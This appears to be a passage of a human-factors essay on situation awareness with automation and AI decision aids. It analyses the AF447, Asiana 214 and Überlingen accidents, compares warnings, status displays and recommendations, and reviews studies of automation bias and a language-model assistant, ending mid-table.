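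Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. Players whose update introduced no new kinds of error did better than before. Those whose update changed where Marvin made errors did worse than they would have without the update.

Before the update, a player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the update makes Marvin more accurate but moves all its errors to objects on which she trusts it, and she keeps playing as before, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones in every 100 objects. Her average falls to 0.2 cents.

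The players did adapt in time, because the game showed them after each object whether they had been right. The doctor has to wait up to a month to learn whether a patient comes back. If she puts a patient on a programme to prevent readmission and he stays well, she may never find out whether the prediction was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also trained real prediction programs, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Most updates involve a smaller change in the training data, so these scores may exaggerate the problem. The researchers could raise compatibility by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old version had got right. Accuracy fell slightly with a mild penalty and further with a heavy one. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), uses the same penalty to look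 for a better balance between compatibility and accuracy. A higher score means only that the two versions agree more often, so developers would still have to test whether people make better decisions with the updated version.

### Why learning systems are hard to model

Endsley argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that people find it harder to learn where AI goes wrong than where earlier automation did, and that this gets harder as the AI becomes more capable and adaptive. Engineers wrote the rules of older systems, so a user could in principle look them up. A system that learns from data has no such list, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on. Users have to work out its limits from experience. Endsley cites research in which users often formed very inaccurate ideas and held on to them when corrected.

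Operators also learn little from experience about a tool's weaknesses when its errors are rare. A controller who sees her tool miss one conflict in about 500 shifts can't learn whether it has trouble with storm detours, steep climbs or something else, and an update may arrive before she sees another miss.

People who realise that they don't know a system's limits can compensate, for example by checking it more often. Endsley doubts that people do realise this, because they judge their own awareness badly. In a survey she cites, 46 per cent of Tesla drivers believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true at different times, but drivers who don't notice that they are paying less attention won't know when to check the system more often.

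Endsley adds that fluent language makes a system's reliability harder to judge, because a confident answer can leave out the sources and signs of doubt that people normally use. Her claim that AI is still not very intelligent was based on systems from early 2023 and is now out of date, but her argument about mental models doesn't depend on it. A more capable system could be harder to understand because it handles more situations and fails in fewer of them.

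She is less persuasive when she treats constant change as typical of AI. Many systems learn only during development and then stay the same until the next release. The Norwegian doctors, for instance, used one version of their software throughout the trial. A developer can announce a new release and describe what has changed, so users have a chance to revise their mental models. But when a system keeps learning during use, there is no single date when users' old knowledge of it becomes outdated.

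## What operators understood in three aviation accidents

Pilots misjudged automation long before any of it learned from data. In the three accidents below, engineers had written every rule the systems followed, and experienced people still misread what was happening. On Air France 447, the automation returned control to the pilots without displaying the reason. On Asiana 214, it stayed on in a mode that did less than the crew expected. Over Überlingen, a crew received an automated instruction to climb just after a controller had told them to descend.

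Cockpit recorders make these cases unusually informative, because they preserve what people said and did before anyone knew the outcome.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure the aircraft's airspeed. It crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

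BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What the aircraft did | What the crew saw, heard or said |
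|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect | An alarm, but no message that the speed readings are unreliable |
| 0:11 | Climbs as the pilot flying raises the nose | "We've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | Nears 37,000 feet, about 50 knots slower | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 0:46 | Approaches the stall, with the nose still rising | A spoken stall warning starts and lasts 54 seconds |
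| 1:37 | Falls at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops |
| 4:23 | Hits the sea | |

The crew could read the aircraft's altitude, thrust and nose angle throughout, but not its angle of attack, which the A330 did not display. In cruise, the normal angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning. At that height, each extra degree corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, so the margin was roughly 40 knots.

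BEA suggest that a better grasp of high-altitude flight would have helped the pilots see how quickly they were using up this margin. An aircraft that climbs without extra thrust pays for height with speed. If thrust exactly balances drag, its speed after climbing a height h is:

v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

At 35,000 feet, the aircraft was moving through the air at about 461 knots, or 237 metres a second. Trading speed for a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) would cut that to 196 metres a second, a loss of about a sixth. The displayed speed fell by a third, from 275 to 185 knots, because the engines at first gave too little thrust for level flight and the rising nose then added drag. No pilot would do this calculation in an emergency, but one who knew that climbing trades speed for height could tell from the altimeter alone that the aircraft was running out of speed and had to descend.

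The pilots lacked different kinds of awareness at different points in the flight. At first, the copilot who was not flying lacked level 1 awareness of his colleague's side-stick inputs, because one pilot can't easily see the other's. He then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. From the second stall warning onwards, both men had plenty of signals but lacked level 2 awareness, the understanding that these signals meant a stall.

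The displays and alarms made the situation harder to understand. None of the messages on the central screen identified the speed readings as the problem, and one gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot where to steer, disappeared and then reappeared with an instruction to climb. Worst of all, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid below that speed. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the speed readings recovered and the warning came back.

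The pilot may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots also often mistake the shaking that comes with a stall for a sign of excessive speed. But he had earlier set maximum thrust, which better fits a belief that the aircraft was stalling, so he may never have settled on one explanation.

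Neither copilot had practised for this situation. In simulators, they had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, when they expected them. They had also rehearsed a loss of reliable airspeed a few months earlier, but without so many messages.

After the accident, Air France replaced the speed probes and revised its manuals and crew training. New probes make the emergency rarer but don't help pilots understand it when it happens. Training does help, provided that pilots practise stalls that surprise them at cruising altitude. BEA also questioned whether the flight director should reappear automatically, and argued that displaying angle of attack and energy would help pilots understand a stall warning. Changes to these displays would improve understanding more directly than another memorised drill.

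### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The American investigators describe the approach in NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014):

1. The crew lined up with the runway 14 nautical miles out. They agreed to keep to 180 knots until 5 miles out, managed the descent badly and ended up too high.
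2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to a preset altitude. That altitude was above him, so the aircraft began to climb.
3. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep the chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed.
4. At 500 feet, the aircraft was close to the correct path and had just slowed to its target of 137 knots. The engines were still at idle.
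5. The speed kept falling. The crew noticed at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The pilots' displays showed the word HOLD and the falling speed. But at 500 feet, path and speed, the two things a pilot would check first, both looked right. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive. If someone had frozen the flight at that moment and asked for the speed, the crew could have answered correctly, but they would have gone wrong on level 3 by expecting the speed to stay there.

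Over the next few seconds they also lost level 1 awareness, because nobody was watching the speed closely enough. In their mental model, the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they had less reason to check it.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this kind of mistake in airline cockpits. A mode error happens when someone acts, or fails to act, in a way that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. For example, a pilot might leave the thrust levers alone as if the autothrottle were controlling speed when it isn't, which can be disastrous. An automation surprise happens when the operator discovers the mismatch because the system does something unexpected. The title of their chapter in Gilson and colleagues, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", expresses the reaction a pilot might have.

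In Asiana 214, the unwanted climb was an automation surprise, and the pilot responded within seconds. His response caused a mode error that the crew did not notice until the aircraft was almost on the ground. A surprise at least makes the crew aware that they have misunderstood the situation. The change to HOLD was more dangerous because an aircraft slowing down at idle looks just like one that is about to settle at its target speed.

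The autothrottle hadn't broken down. The NTSB describes the loss of automatic speed control as unintended and says that Boeing's documentation didn't adequately explain the complexities of the systems involved. The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said in Military Aerospace's *Mismanaged approach, airspeed, misunderstanding of complex avionics* (2014) that the crew had relied too much on systems without fully understanding how they interacted.

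Among its 27 recommendations, the NTSB asked the American regulator to make Boeing develop training that improves pilots' understanding of autothrottle modes, and to require airlines to use it. This training aims to correct pilots' mental models as well as their procedures. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists better mental models as only one of four remedies for mode error, along with better feedback, "forcing functions" that block an action that doesn't fit the current mode, and better coordination between people and machines. With training alone, pilots must still notice one word on a display during the busiest part of the flight. An unmistakable low-speed alert would help even a pilot who didn't know about HOLD mode.

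### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on tracks that crossed at a right angle. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

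| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend" | |
| 29 | Continues down | Descending | Repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
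| 13 | | Reports its TCAS descent by radio | |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so each had descended 1,110 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the controller's instruction would have taken the Tupolev 1,110 feet beneath it. The Boeing's descent would have produced the same gap if the Tupolev had stayed level, and a wider one if the Tupolev had climbed. Either solution would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, but each crew followed a different one.

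The controller saw two aircraft at the same height and told one to descend. He acted too late to guarantee the required separation, but his instruction made sense given what he knew. His screen did not show the TCAS instructions, so he could learn of them only by radio, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision. He was also working alone at night, and maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from his radar display.

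The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instruction. A controller had mentioned conflicting traffic and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to obey in the same second that TCAS told them to climb. When the copilot pointed out that TCAS "says climb", the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The international rules on whether to follow TCAS or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory.

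The Tupolev's crew had some warning. They knew that the two instructions conflicted, which the controller did not. They had also found the Boeing on their display and discussed it for well over a minute. About half a minute before the collision, the navigator said it would pass beneath them, which was a good reason not to descend. But they did not know that the Boeing's pilots had received the matching instruction to descend. Someone with a good mental model of TCAS could have inferred this, since the systems on two aircraft coordinate their advice.

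The controller made the crew's task harder by telling them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The crew may have wondered whether there was a second aircraft they couldn't see.

The controller lacked level 1 information because he could not see the advisories. His level 3 projection was therefore also wrong, as he expected the Boeing to stay at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev's crew had the level 1 facts but did not put them together. Theories of shared awareness deal with how people and machines can avoid such differences in understanding, but here nobody had a complete understanding to share.

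International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, which is a good change of procedure. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators argued that TCAS was designed for crews to respond in only one way, by following its instructions. A crew that obeys the rule doesn't need to know what the controller can see or what the other aircraft will do.

But the rule works only if pilots obey it under pressure. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 0.6 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 50 feet vertically. One crew had first followed TCAS, then returned to the controller's instructions, according to the Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum. The rule also doesn't make the controller any better informed until a pilot speaks up.

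### What "loss of situation awareness" adds

The foreword to Gilson and colleagues states that loss of situation awareness "has resulted in" several famous accidents, which treats it as a cause, like an engine fire. Sidney Dekker objects that the phrase often describes only the gap between what investigators know now and what the crew knew then. It is circular to explain a crash by a loss of awareness inferred only from the crash, but the recordings allow a fairer test of what the crew understood.

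For Air France 447, the phrase "loss of situation awareness" is useful if it refers to a particular false belief. A pilot's belief that the aircraft was flying too fast can explain why he cut the thrust while it was losing speed, which a list of confusing displays can't. The evidence for that belief includes his own words as well as the crash.

Even so, the crew's loss of awareness better explains why they did not recover from the stall than why they got into it. BEA looked at earlier flights on which A330 or A340 crews had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Those crews didn't carry out the emergency manoeuvre either, and most who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They survived, so doubting the warning can't be what set Air France 447 apart. The more important difference was the long nose-up input. BEA offers several possible reasons for it but doesn't choose one.

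"Lost awareness" is too vague to be much use for Asiana 214. It would cover both not watching the speed, which calls for better monitoring, and not knowing what the autothrottle's HOLD mode does, which calls for better training or design.

The phrase "loss of situation awareness" is misleading for Überlingen, because people can't lose awareness they never had. Lloyd Hitchcock argued in Gilson and colleagues that far more accidents come from a faulty picture of the situation than from having no picture. All three accidents support his argument. At Überlingen, the controller's picture was coherent, and it was correct until the Boeing began to descend.

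In hindsight, we know which of the alarms on Air France 447 mattered, that HOLD was the word to look for, and that both aircraft over Überlingen were descending. The table of that collision also relies on hindsight, since no one involved had all the facts it lists. In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) worked out the timeline from the perspective of both crews and the controller, which is a better way to judge what each of them could have done.

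Woods and colleagues argue that knowing an outcome biases how people judge the decisions that led to it. They treat human error as a symptom, and therefore as the starting point for an investigation. Press reports often go no further than the error. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* summed up the Überlingen findings as mainly human error, although the investigators also blamed contradictory rules and a management that had for years let one controller work alone at night.

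This argument applies to managers and designers as well as pilots, because they didn't know the outcome either. Woods and colleagues acknowledge this in a parable where the organisation's staff protest that nobody told them what would happen. A reasonable test is whether evidence of the risk existed beforehand. The night staffing in Zurich was a familiar practice, and reports of blocked speed probes had reached Air France's pilots before June 2009. Criticising how the organisations dealt with those risks relies much less on hindsight than criticising a pilot for missing one alarm among many.

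## Warnings, status displays and recommendations compared

Over Überlingen, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb but did not show them that the Boeing's crew had been instructed to descend. Displaying the Boeing's instruction would have left the pilots to decide how to respond, but they had only 36 seconds. Designers of decision support often have to choose between saving time by having the software do more of the analysis and leaving more of it to operators, which gives them a reason to understand the situation.

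### What each form leaves to the operator

Suppose again that aircraft A and B are due to pass 2.8 miles apart. The controller's software could help her in five ways.

| Form of support | What the controller sees | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered alarms | An alert for A and B at the top of a short list | What the problem is and how to solve it |
| Status display | A reaches the crossing point first; closest distance 2.8 miles | Whether this is right, and how to solve it |
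| Predictive display | The positions of both aircraft over the next few minutes | Whether the prediction will hold, and how to solve the conflict |
| Recommended action | Turn B behind A | Whether to accept |
| Critique | A warning that the turn she has proposed would bring B close to a third aircraft | The original problem, a first solution and a better one |

Filtered alarms build awareness if they alert the controller to a serious problem while she still has time to study it, but they replace awareness if she treats the short list as the whole situation. For example, the filter might rank an alert that B has left its planned route as minor, even though the route change explains why other tools are giving wrong answers.

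A status display supplies comprehension, which is level 2 of situation awareness. It can correct a controller who has misread the traffic, but she may remember the display's conclusion without working out for herself how the two aircraft's tracks relate. A predictive display supplies projection, which is level 3. Seeing aircraft B's future path on the map might prompt her to notice a storm in the way. But if she reads only the predicted distance between the aircraft, she has stopped projecting, and she may not notice that the prediction is based on B staying on its planned route.

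Recommended actions save the most time. When the software recommends a turn, working out why can build the controller's awareness, especially if she hadn't thought of that turn herself. But she can also accept it without asking why.

Critiques come after the controller has made a plan, so she must already have found the problem and thought about it. The "what-if" probe, which checks an instruction before she issues it, works this way. But a controller who hasn't noticed A and B has no plan for them, so she gets no critique. Another controller could try different turns until the warnings stop, which takes very little understanding.

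### Warnings that start the search

Pilots flying in icing conditions need warnings because they often have to suspect ice before they look for it. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, surveyed regional airline pilots and found that 93 per cent relied mainly on visual checks. Only 386 of the 6,407 pilots they contacted replied, so the exact figure may not be representative. But visual checks have limits for all pilots, who can't always see the tailplane (the small wing at the back of the aircraft), especially at night.

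Bragg and colleagues were developing a system that uses the way an aircraft flies to estimate how badly ice has affected its performance. They matched each step of the pilot's response with a form of support. A strip across the pilot's forward view attracts attention, a status display shows where the ice is, a trend display shows how it is developing, and a command display recommends what to do.

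The attention strip leaves nearly all of the thinking to pilots, so it replaces little of their understanding. Its main risk is that pilots who get used to it may stop looking for ice when it is off. Warnings also compete for attention with everything else on the instrument panel, so the team tested vibrations as an alternative with 24 pilots and considered the results promising.

### When the information is wrong

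A fair comparison of status displays and recommendations has to include cases in which both are wrong. Crocoll and Coury included such cases in *Status or Recommendation* (1990), which used a simulated air-defence task. People received information about an aircraft's identity, a recommendation on whether to engage it, or both. All three kinds of support helped when they were correct, but when they were wrong, performance suffered least among people who had only the status information.

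*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a similar comparison with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to landing in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The location matters because pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but usually have to pull back on the controls to recover from a tailplane stall.

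The aids were right 70 per cent of the time. Bragg and colleagues report how often the aircraft stalled, with the two displays combined:

| Information the pilot received | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Correct | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

Pilots did worse with wrong information from either display than with no information. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm when it came from the command display and when pilots didn't know the type of icing well. Both results make sense if pilots reject wrong information mainly by comparing it with what they can see and feel, since a pilot who has never experienced tailplane icing has little to compare it with.

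The stall rates also show that the aids did more harm than good overall. If 70 per cent of approaches had the lower stall rate and 30 per cent the higher one, the average is:

0.70 × 18 + 0.30 × 89 = 39 per cent

This is worse than the 30 per cent for pilots who had no aid. Write r for the proportion of the time that the aid is right. The aid breaks even when:

18r + 89(1 − r) = 30

This gives r = 0.83, so the aid would have to be right about five times in six just to do no harm. The real threshold may be higher, because pilots would probably follow a more reliable aid more readily and so do even worse when it was wrong.

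Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, are less categorical. They suggest that command displays may be preferable for urgent problems such as a stall, and status displays when a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has time to think. But a stall close to the ground is urgent and a wrong response to it is very serious, so their advice supports both displays in the situation they studied. The choice would then depend on the aid's reliability and on separate stall rates for each display.

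Pilots who have more time can use status information well. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* describes a web experiment in which 230 pilots chose routes around icing. They made better decisions with graphical icing displays than with the text reports then in use.

Neither icing experiment shows whether the displays changed awareness, because stalls and route choices measure performance.

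### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers use the term automation bias for two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, like a pilot who pulls back because the command display wrongly indicates tailplane ice. In an error of omission, the operator misses an event because the system did not flag it, like a controller who overlooks a conflict between two aircraft because one aircraft's detour is missing from the software.

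Automation bias differs from complacency, which concerns how often people check. A pilot with automation bias could check every instrument and still give the command display more weight than the shaking of the aircraft. More checking would not help, because he already has the evidence and is misjudging it.

A mistake made after wrong advice doesn't by itself prove bias, since people also make mistakes without advice. In the icing experiment, pilots with no aid stalled on 30 per cent of approaches, so wrong information can account for at most 59 percentage points of the 89 per cent stall rate. Following an aid that turns out to be wrong can also be reasonable. Someone with no other evidence should usually follow advice that is right 70 per cent of the time. The pilots did have other evidence, and on average they would have stalled less without the aid.

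Recommendations are especially likely to cause errors of commission because they can be hard to check. Suppose the controller's tool uses a speed of 540 knots for B when the true speed is 480. It calculates that B will reach the crossing point about 7 seconds before A, and that delaying A by about 44 seconds would keep them 5 miles apart. In fact A will arrive first, and the delay would cut their closest distance from 2.8 miles to 1.3.

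A status display based on the same mistake would show B crossing first. The controller could see that this is wrong, because both labels on her screen show 480 knots and A is 4 miles closer. "Delay A" is an ordinary instruction that does not show the predicted crossing order, so she can discover that it is wrong only by working out the conflict herself, which the tool was meant to spare her.

The recommendation also gives her a reason to stop looking. Before it appears, she can't choose a turn without knowing where A and B are going. Afterwards she has an answer, and further evidence can only confirm it or create more work. This could explain why, in the 2014 meta-analysis, recovery seemed to suffer most when automation began to select actions, although that result came from only two experiments.

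A status display loses its advantage if the operator can't check it. If the labels on the controller's screen also showed 540 knots for B, the false status would look correct. A bare "conflict" alert would be no easier to check than the recommendation, because it doesn't show which aircraft the software predicts will cross first.

### Pilots who planned their own routes

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how computer suggestions affect this search for evidence. They asked 30 airline pilots to think aloud while changing a flight's route in response to problems such as storms. Ten pilots used each version of a planning tool:

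- In the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- In the constraints version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

In the sketching version, the pilot proposed a route and the computer calculated its consequences, which is close to a critique. All three versions displayed the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead.

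In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the route from Portland to Chicago. One pilot with the sketching version drew one route to the north and another to the south. While drawing the southern route, he realised that the storms "could move a little further south" than the forecast showed, so he adjusted that route. He then chose the northern route because it was shorter.

A pilot with the constraints version had already decided to go north when he asked the computer for a route. He recognised its answer as roughly what he had in mind and checked it against the weather. A pilot with the automatic version began by evaluating the route the computer had already put on the map. Their comments show how a pilot may discover a weakness in the forecast while making a plan, even if he then rejects that plan. However, three people can't establish a pattern, and the computer's suggestion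 was sound in this case.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would treat the forecast as certain and therefore suggest a poor route. They wanted to see whether pilots who received a suggestion automatically would fail to apply what they knew about forecasts. They found that one of the three interface designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route.

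With two groups of ten pilots, "four times as many" can mean only 4 against 1 or 8 against 2. A difference of 4 to 1 could easily be chance, but 8 to 2 would be much harder to dismiss. The pilots' spoken comments make the experiment more informative than its size suggests, because they record what pilots considered as well as what they chose.

Making pilots plan for themselves also has drawbacks. The researchers expected those with only the sketching tool to have more trouble finding efficient routes when there were many possibilities. In the second case, they expected some of these pilots to overlook strong headwinds and choose a slower route to the south, a mistake that a computer searching all the routes doesn't make.

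Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) note in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that designers usually keep a person "in the loop" to guard against situations they didn't foresee. But a poor suggestion can influence the person who is supposed to catch it. One remedy would be for the computer to withhold its route until the pilot has sketched one. Both would then still search for a route, but this would take longer, so it is better suited to avoiding a storm an hour away than to recovering from a stall.

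### Four kinds of support in a chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested newer kinds of support in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 of them.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
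| 1 | Not prioritised | Paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | Paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

The AI system detected the fault early, displayed the fault's likely consequences and recommended recovery steps. The steps were much shorter than the standard procedure and were adapted to the state of the plant.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the moderate one, the main nitrogen supply failed. They had to switch to a backup that started slowly and control a pump to keep the pressure up in the meantime. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Participants couldn't repair this fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor stable for 18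 minutes while a colleague in the plant fixed it.

The researchers used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success, so the percentages below may differ from the share of participants who succeeded.

| Fault and model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Simple, logistic regression | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
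| Moderate, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Moderate, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Hardest, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Hardest, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In the simple and moderate faults, the AI system mainly made people faster. Group 4 reacted and recovered sooner than group 3 and had fewer alarms. It also had better overall performance ratings, but for these faults the ratings were based on recovery time, so they are not separate evidence. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people failed.

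For the hardest fault, the models rank different groups first. Amazu and colleagues emphasise the Bayesian network, in which the group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures ranks first. The logistic regression ranks the AI group first, but it uses a single coefficient for group number, which assumes that moving up a group changes the odds of success in the same direction for every fault. It is therefore poorly suited to finding a tool that helps with one fault and hinders with another, a pattern the Bayesian network can represent.

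The network's figures come from only 21 to 23 people per group. The researchers tested only neighbouring groups against each other, and in the hardest fault, only groups 1 and 2 differed significantly in how many people failed (p = 0.034). They ran 31 tests on that pair, so they could expect one or two results below 0.05 by chance. The study therefore gives moderate support for prioritising alarms when many go off at once. It doesn't establish that paper procedures are better than AI support, because the researchers never compared groups 2 and 4 directly.

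The AI result is harder to interpret because everyone with AI support also had on-screen procedures. In the network's estimates, group 3 did worse than group 2 even with no AI involved. Reading procedures on a screen already full of alarms may have caused the problem. A fifth group with AI support and paper procedures would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from that of the on-screen procedures.

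Amazu and colleagues collected SART self-ratings and SPAM response times but used them to predict failures, not to compare awareness between groups. Higher SART ratings went with fewer failures, while SPAM response times did not improve the prediction enough to stay in the model. If participants gave their SART ratings after the task, as is usual, those who had just seen the reactor overheat may have rated their understanding lower because of it.

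The researchers also treat some behaviour as evidence of awareness, but they interpret it inconsistently. They describe acknowledging many alarms as a possible sign that someone has failed to pick out the critical one, yet when group 2 acknowledged more alarms than group 1, they took it as a sign of better alarm management. Either interpretation could be right, so counting acknowledged alarms can't replace asking participants about the state of the reactor.

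The experiment also didn't compare correct with incorrect AI advice, so it can't measure automation bias. It doesn't show how experienced operators would perform either. They might need less help with the simple faults and be better at recognising when the AI system's short procedure had left out something they needed.

### Advice from language models

Large language models can provide almost any of these forms of support. A plant operator could ask one what an alarm means, what will happen next, what to do or what is wrong with her plan. The form of support depends more on what she asks than on what the designer chose. Under time pressure she may well ask what to do, even if a critique of her plan would be safer. If the model only answers questions, she also has to notice a problem before it can help her.

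Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a language-model assistant for military analysts who identify radars and other electronic equipment in aerial images. It runs without an internet connection because the analysts can't send classified material to outside computers. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds 20 possibly relevant passages in the technical manuals and ranks them again more carefully. It then gives up to five of those passages to the language model, which writes an answer that cites its sources.

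Unlike a bare recommendation, a citation gives the analyst something to check, but it helps only if she opens the manual. Whether explanations lead people to check advice or simply trust it is a separate problem.

In their pilot study, the researchers gave four Brazilian Air Force analysts and the assistant the same ten-question multiple-choice test on the manual, which the analysts could consult. Both scored 8 out of 10, but the analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes and the assistant took 7.1. The analysts also wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand of this work at 6 out of 7.

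This test measures accuracy, speed and how demanding the manual work is. It does not measure situation awareness, and none of the analysts worked with the assistant's help. Dantas and colleagues present it as a baseline for a later experiment in which analysts will use the assistant. The questionnaires they name for that experiment cover workload, usability, trust and willingness to use the system, so it could still fail to measure what the analysts understand.

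Evaluations of AI for security work often have a similar gap. Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi reviewed up to 40 studies in *State-of-the-art in human-centric studies of AI-enhanced situational awareness* and noted that researchers frequently judge these systems by technical measures such as accuracy.

The equal scores in the Brazilian study don't show whether the analysts and the assistant would make a good team. They could catch some of each other's mistakes if they tended to get different questions wrong, but if they got the same ones wrong, the analysts would probably agree with the assistant's errors and become more confident in them.

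The analyst also needs time to catch mistakes. The assistant was 19.4 minutes faster over ten questions, or just under two minutes per question. If she spends two minutes checking each answer against the manual, she saves no time, and if she checks none, she accepts two wrong answers in ten. She could save time safely if she knew which answers to doubt and checked only those.

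## Showing what the system is doing and why

Software can help an analyst decide which answers to doubt by showing how it reached them. Transparency means showing, as the system works, what it is doing, why, and what it predicts. Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for what it has recommended or done. According to Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, transparency supports situation awareness because it concerns the present and near future, while explanation mostly concerns the past and builds the operator's mental model of the system.

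Transparency and explanation would both help a controller whose tool has missed the conflict between A and B because nobody entered B's detour. A transparent display could draw the route the software is using for B, and she would see that the aircraft isn't on it. An explanation after her shift could teach her that the tool ignores detours until somebody enters them, which would be too late for A and B but might help her catch a similar conflict later.

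The distinction blurs if the tool recommends turning B behind A and adds "because A will reach the crossing point first". This is an explanation because it gives a reason for the recommendation, but the controller reads it before she acts, and it tells her about the next five minutes. The National Academies accept that people can use an explanation before a decision if they have time, and they include a system's reasons among the things a transparent display should show.

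Classifying a tool's messages by what they are about is more useful than classifying them by when they appear. "A will cross first" is about the traffic, and the controller can check it against her screen. "The tool ranks turns by the delay they cause" is about the software, and it helps her predict the next recommendation. When she has under five minutes to act, she needs the message about the traffic. She can learn how the software works in a quiet hour or a training course.

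Engineers in other fields use "transparent" in almost the opposite sense, for technology that people don't notice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call this "seeing-through" transparency and contrast it with "seeing-into", the kind that Endsley means. They illustrate the danger of seeing-through transparency with the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents. The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push its nose down, and emails between the developers and the regulator show that it was deliberately made invisible. Hiding automation can free people's attention for other work, but only if they never have to correct what it does.

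### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the best-known model of what to display. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to describe what an operator needs to know about an "agent", meaning software or a robot that plans and acts with some independence.

Suppose a storm blocks B's route and the software recommends a detour to the south.

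| Level | Information in the model | What the controller might see |
|---|---|---|
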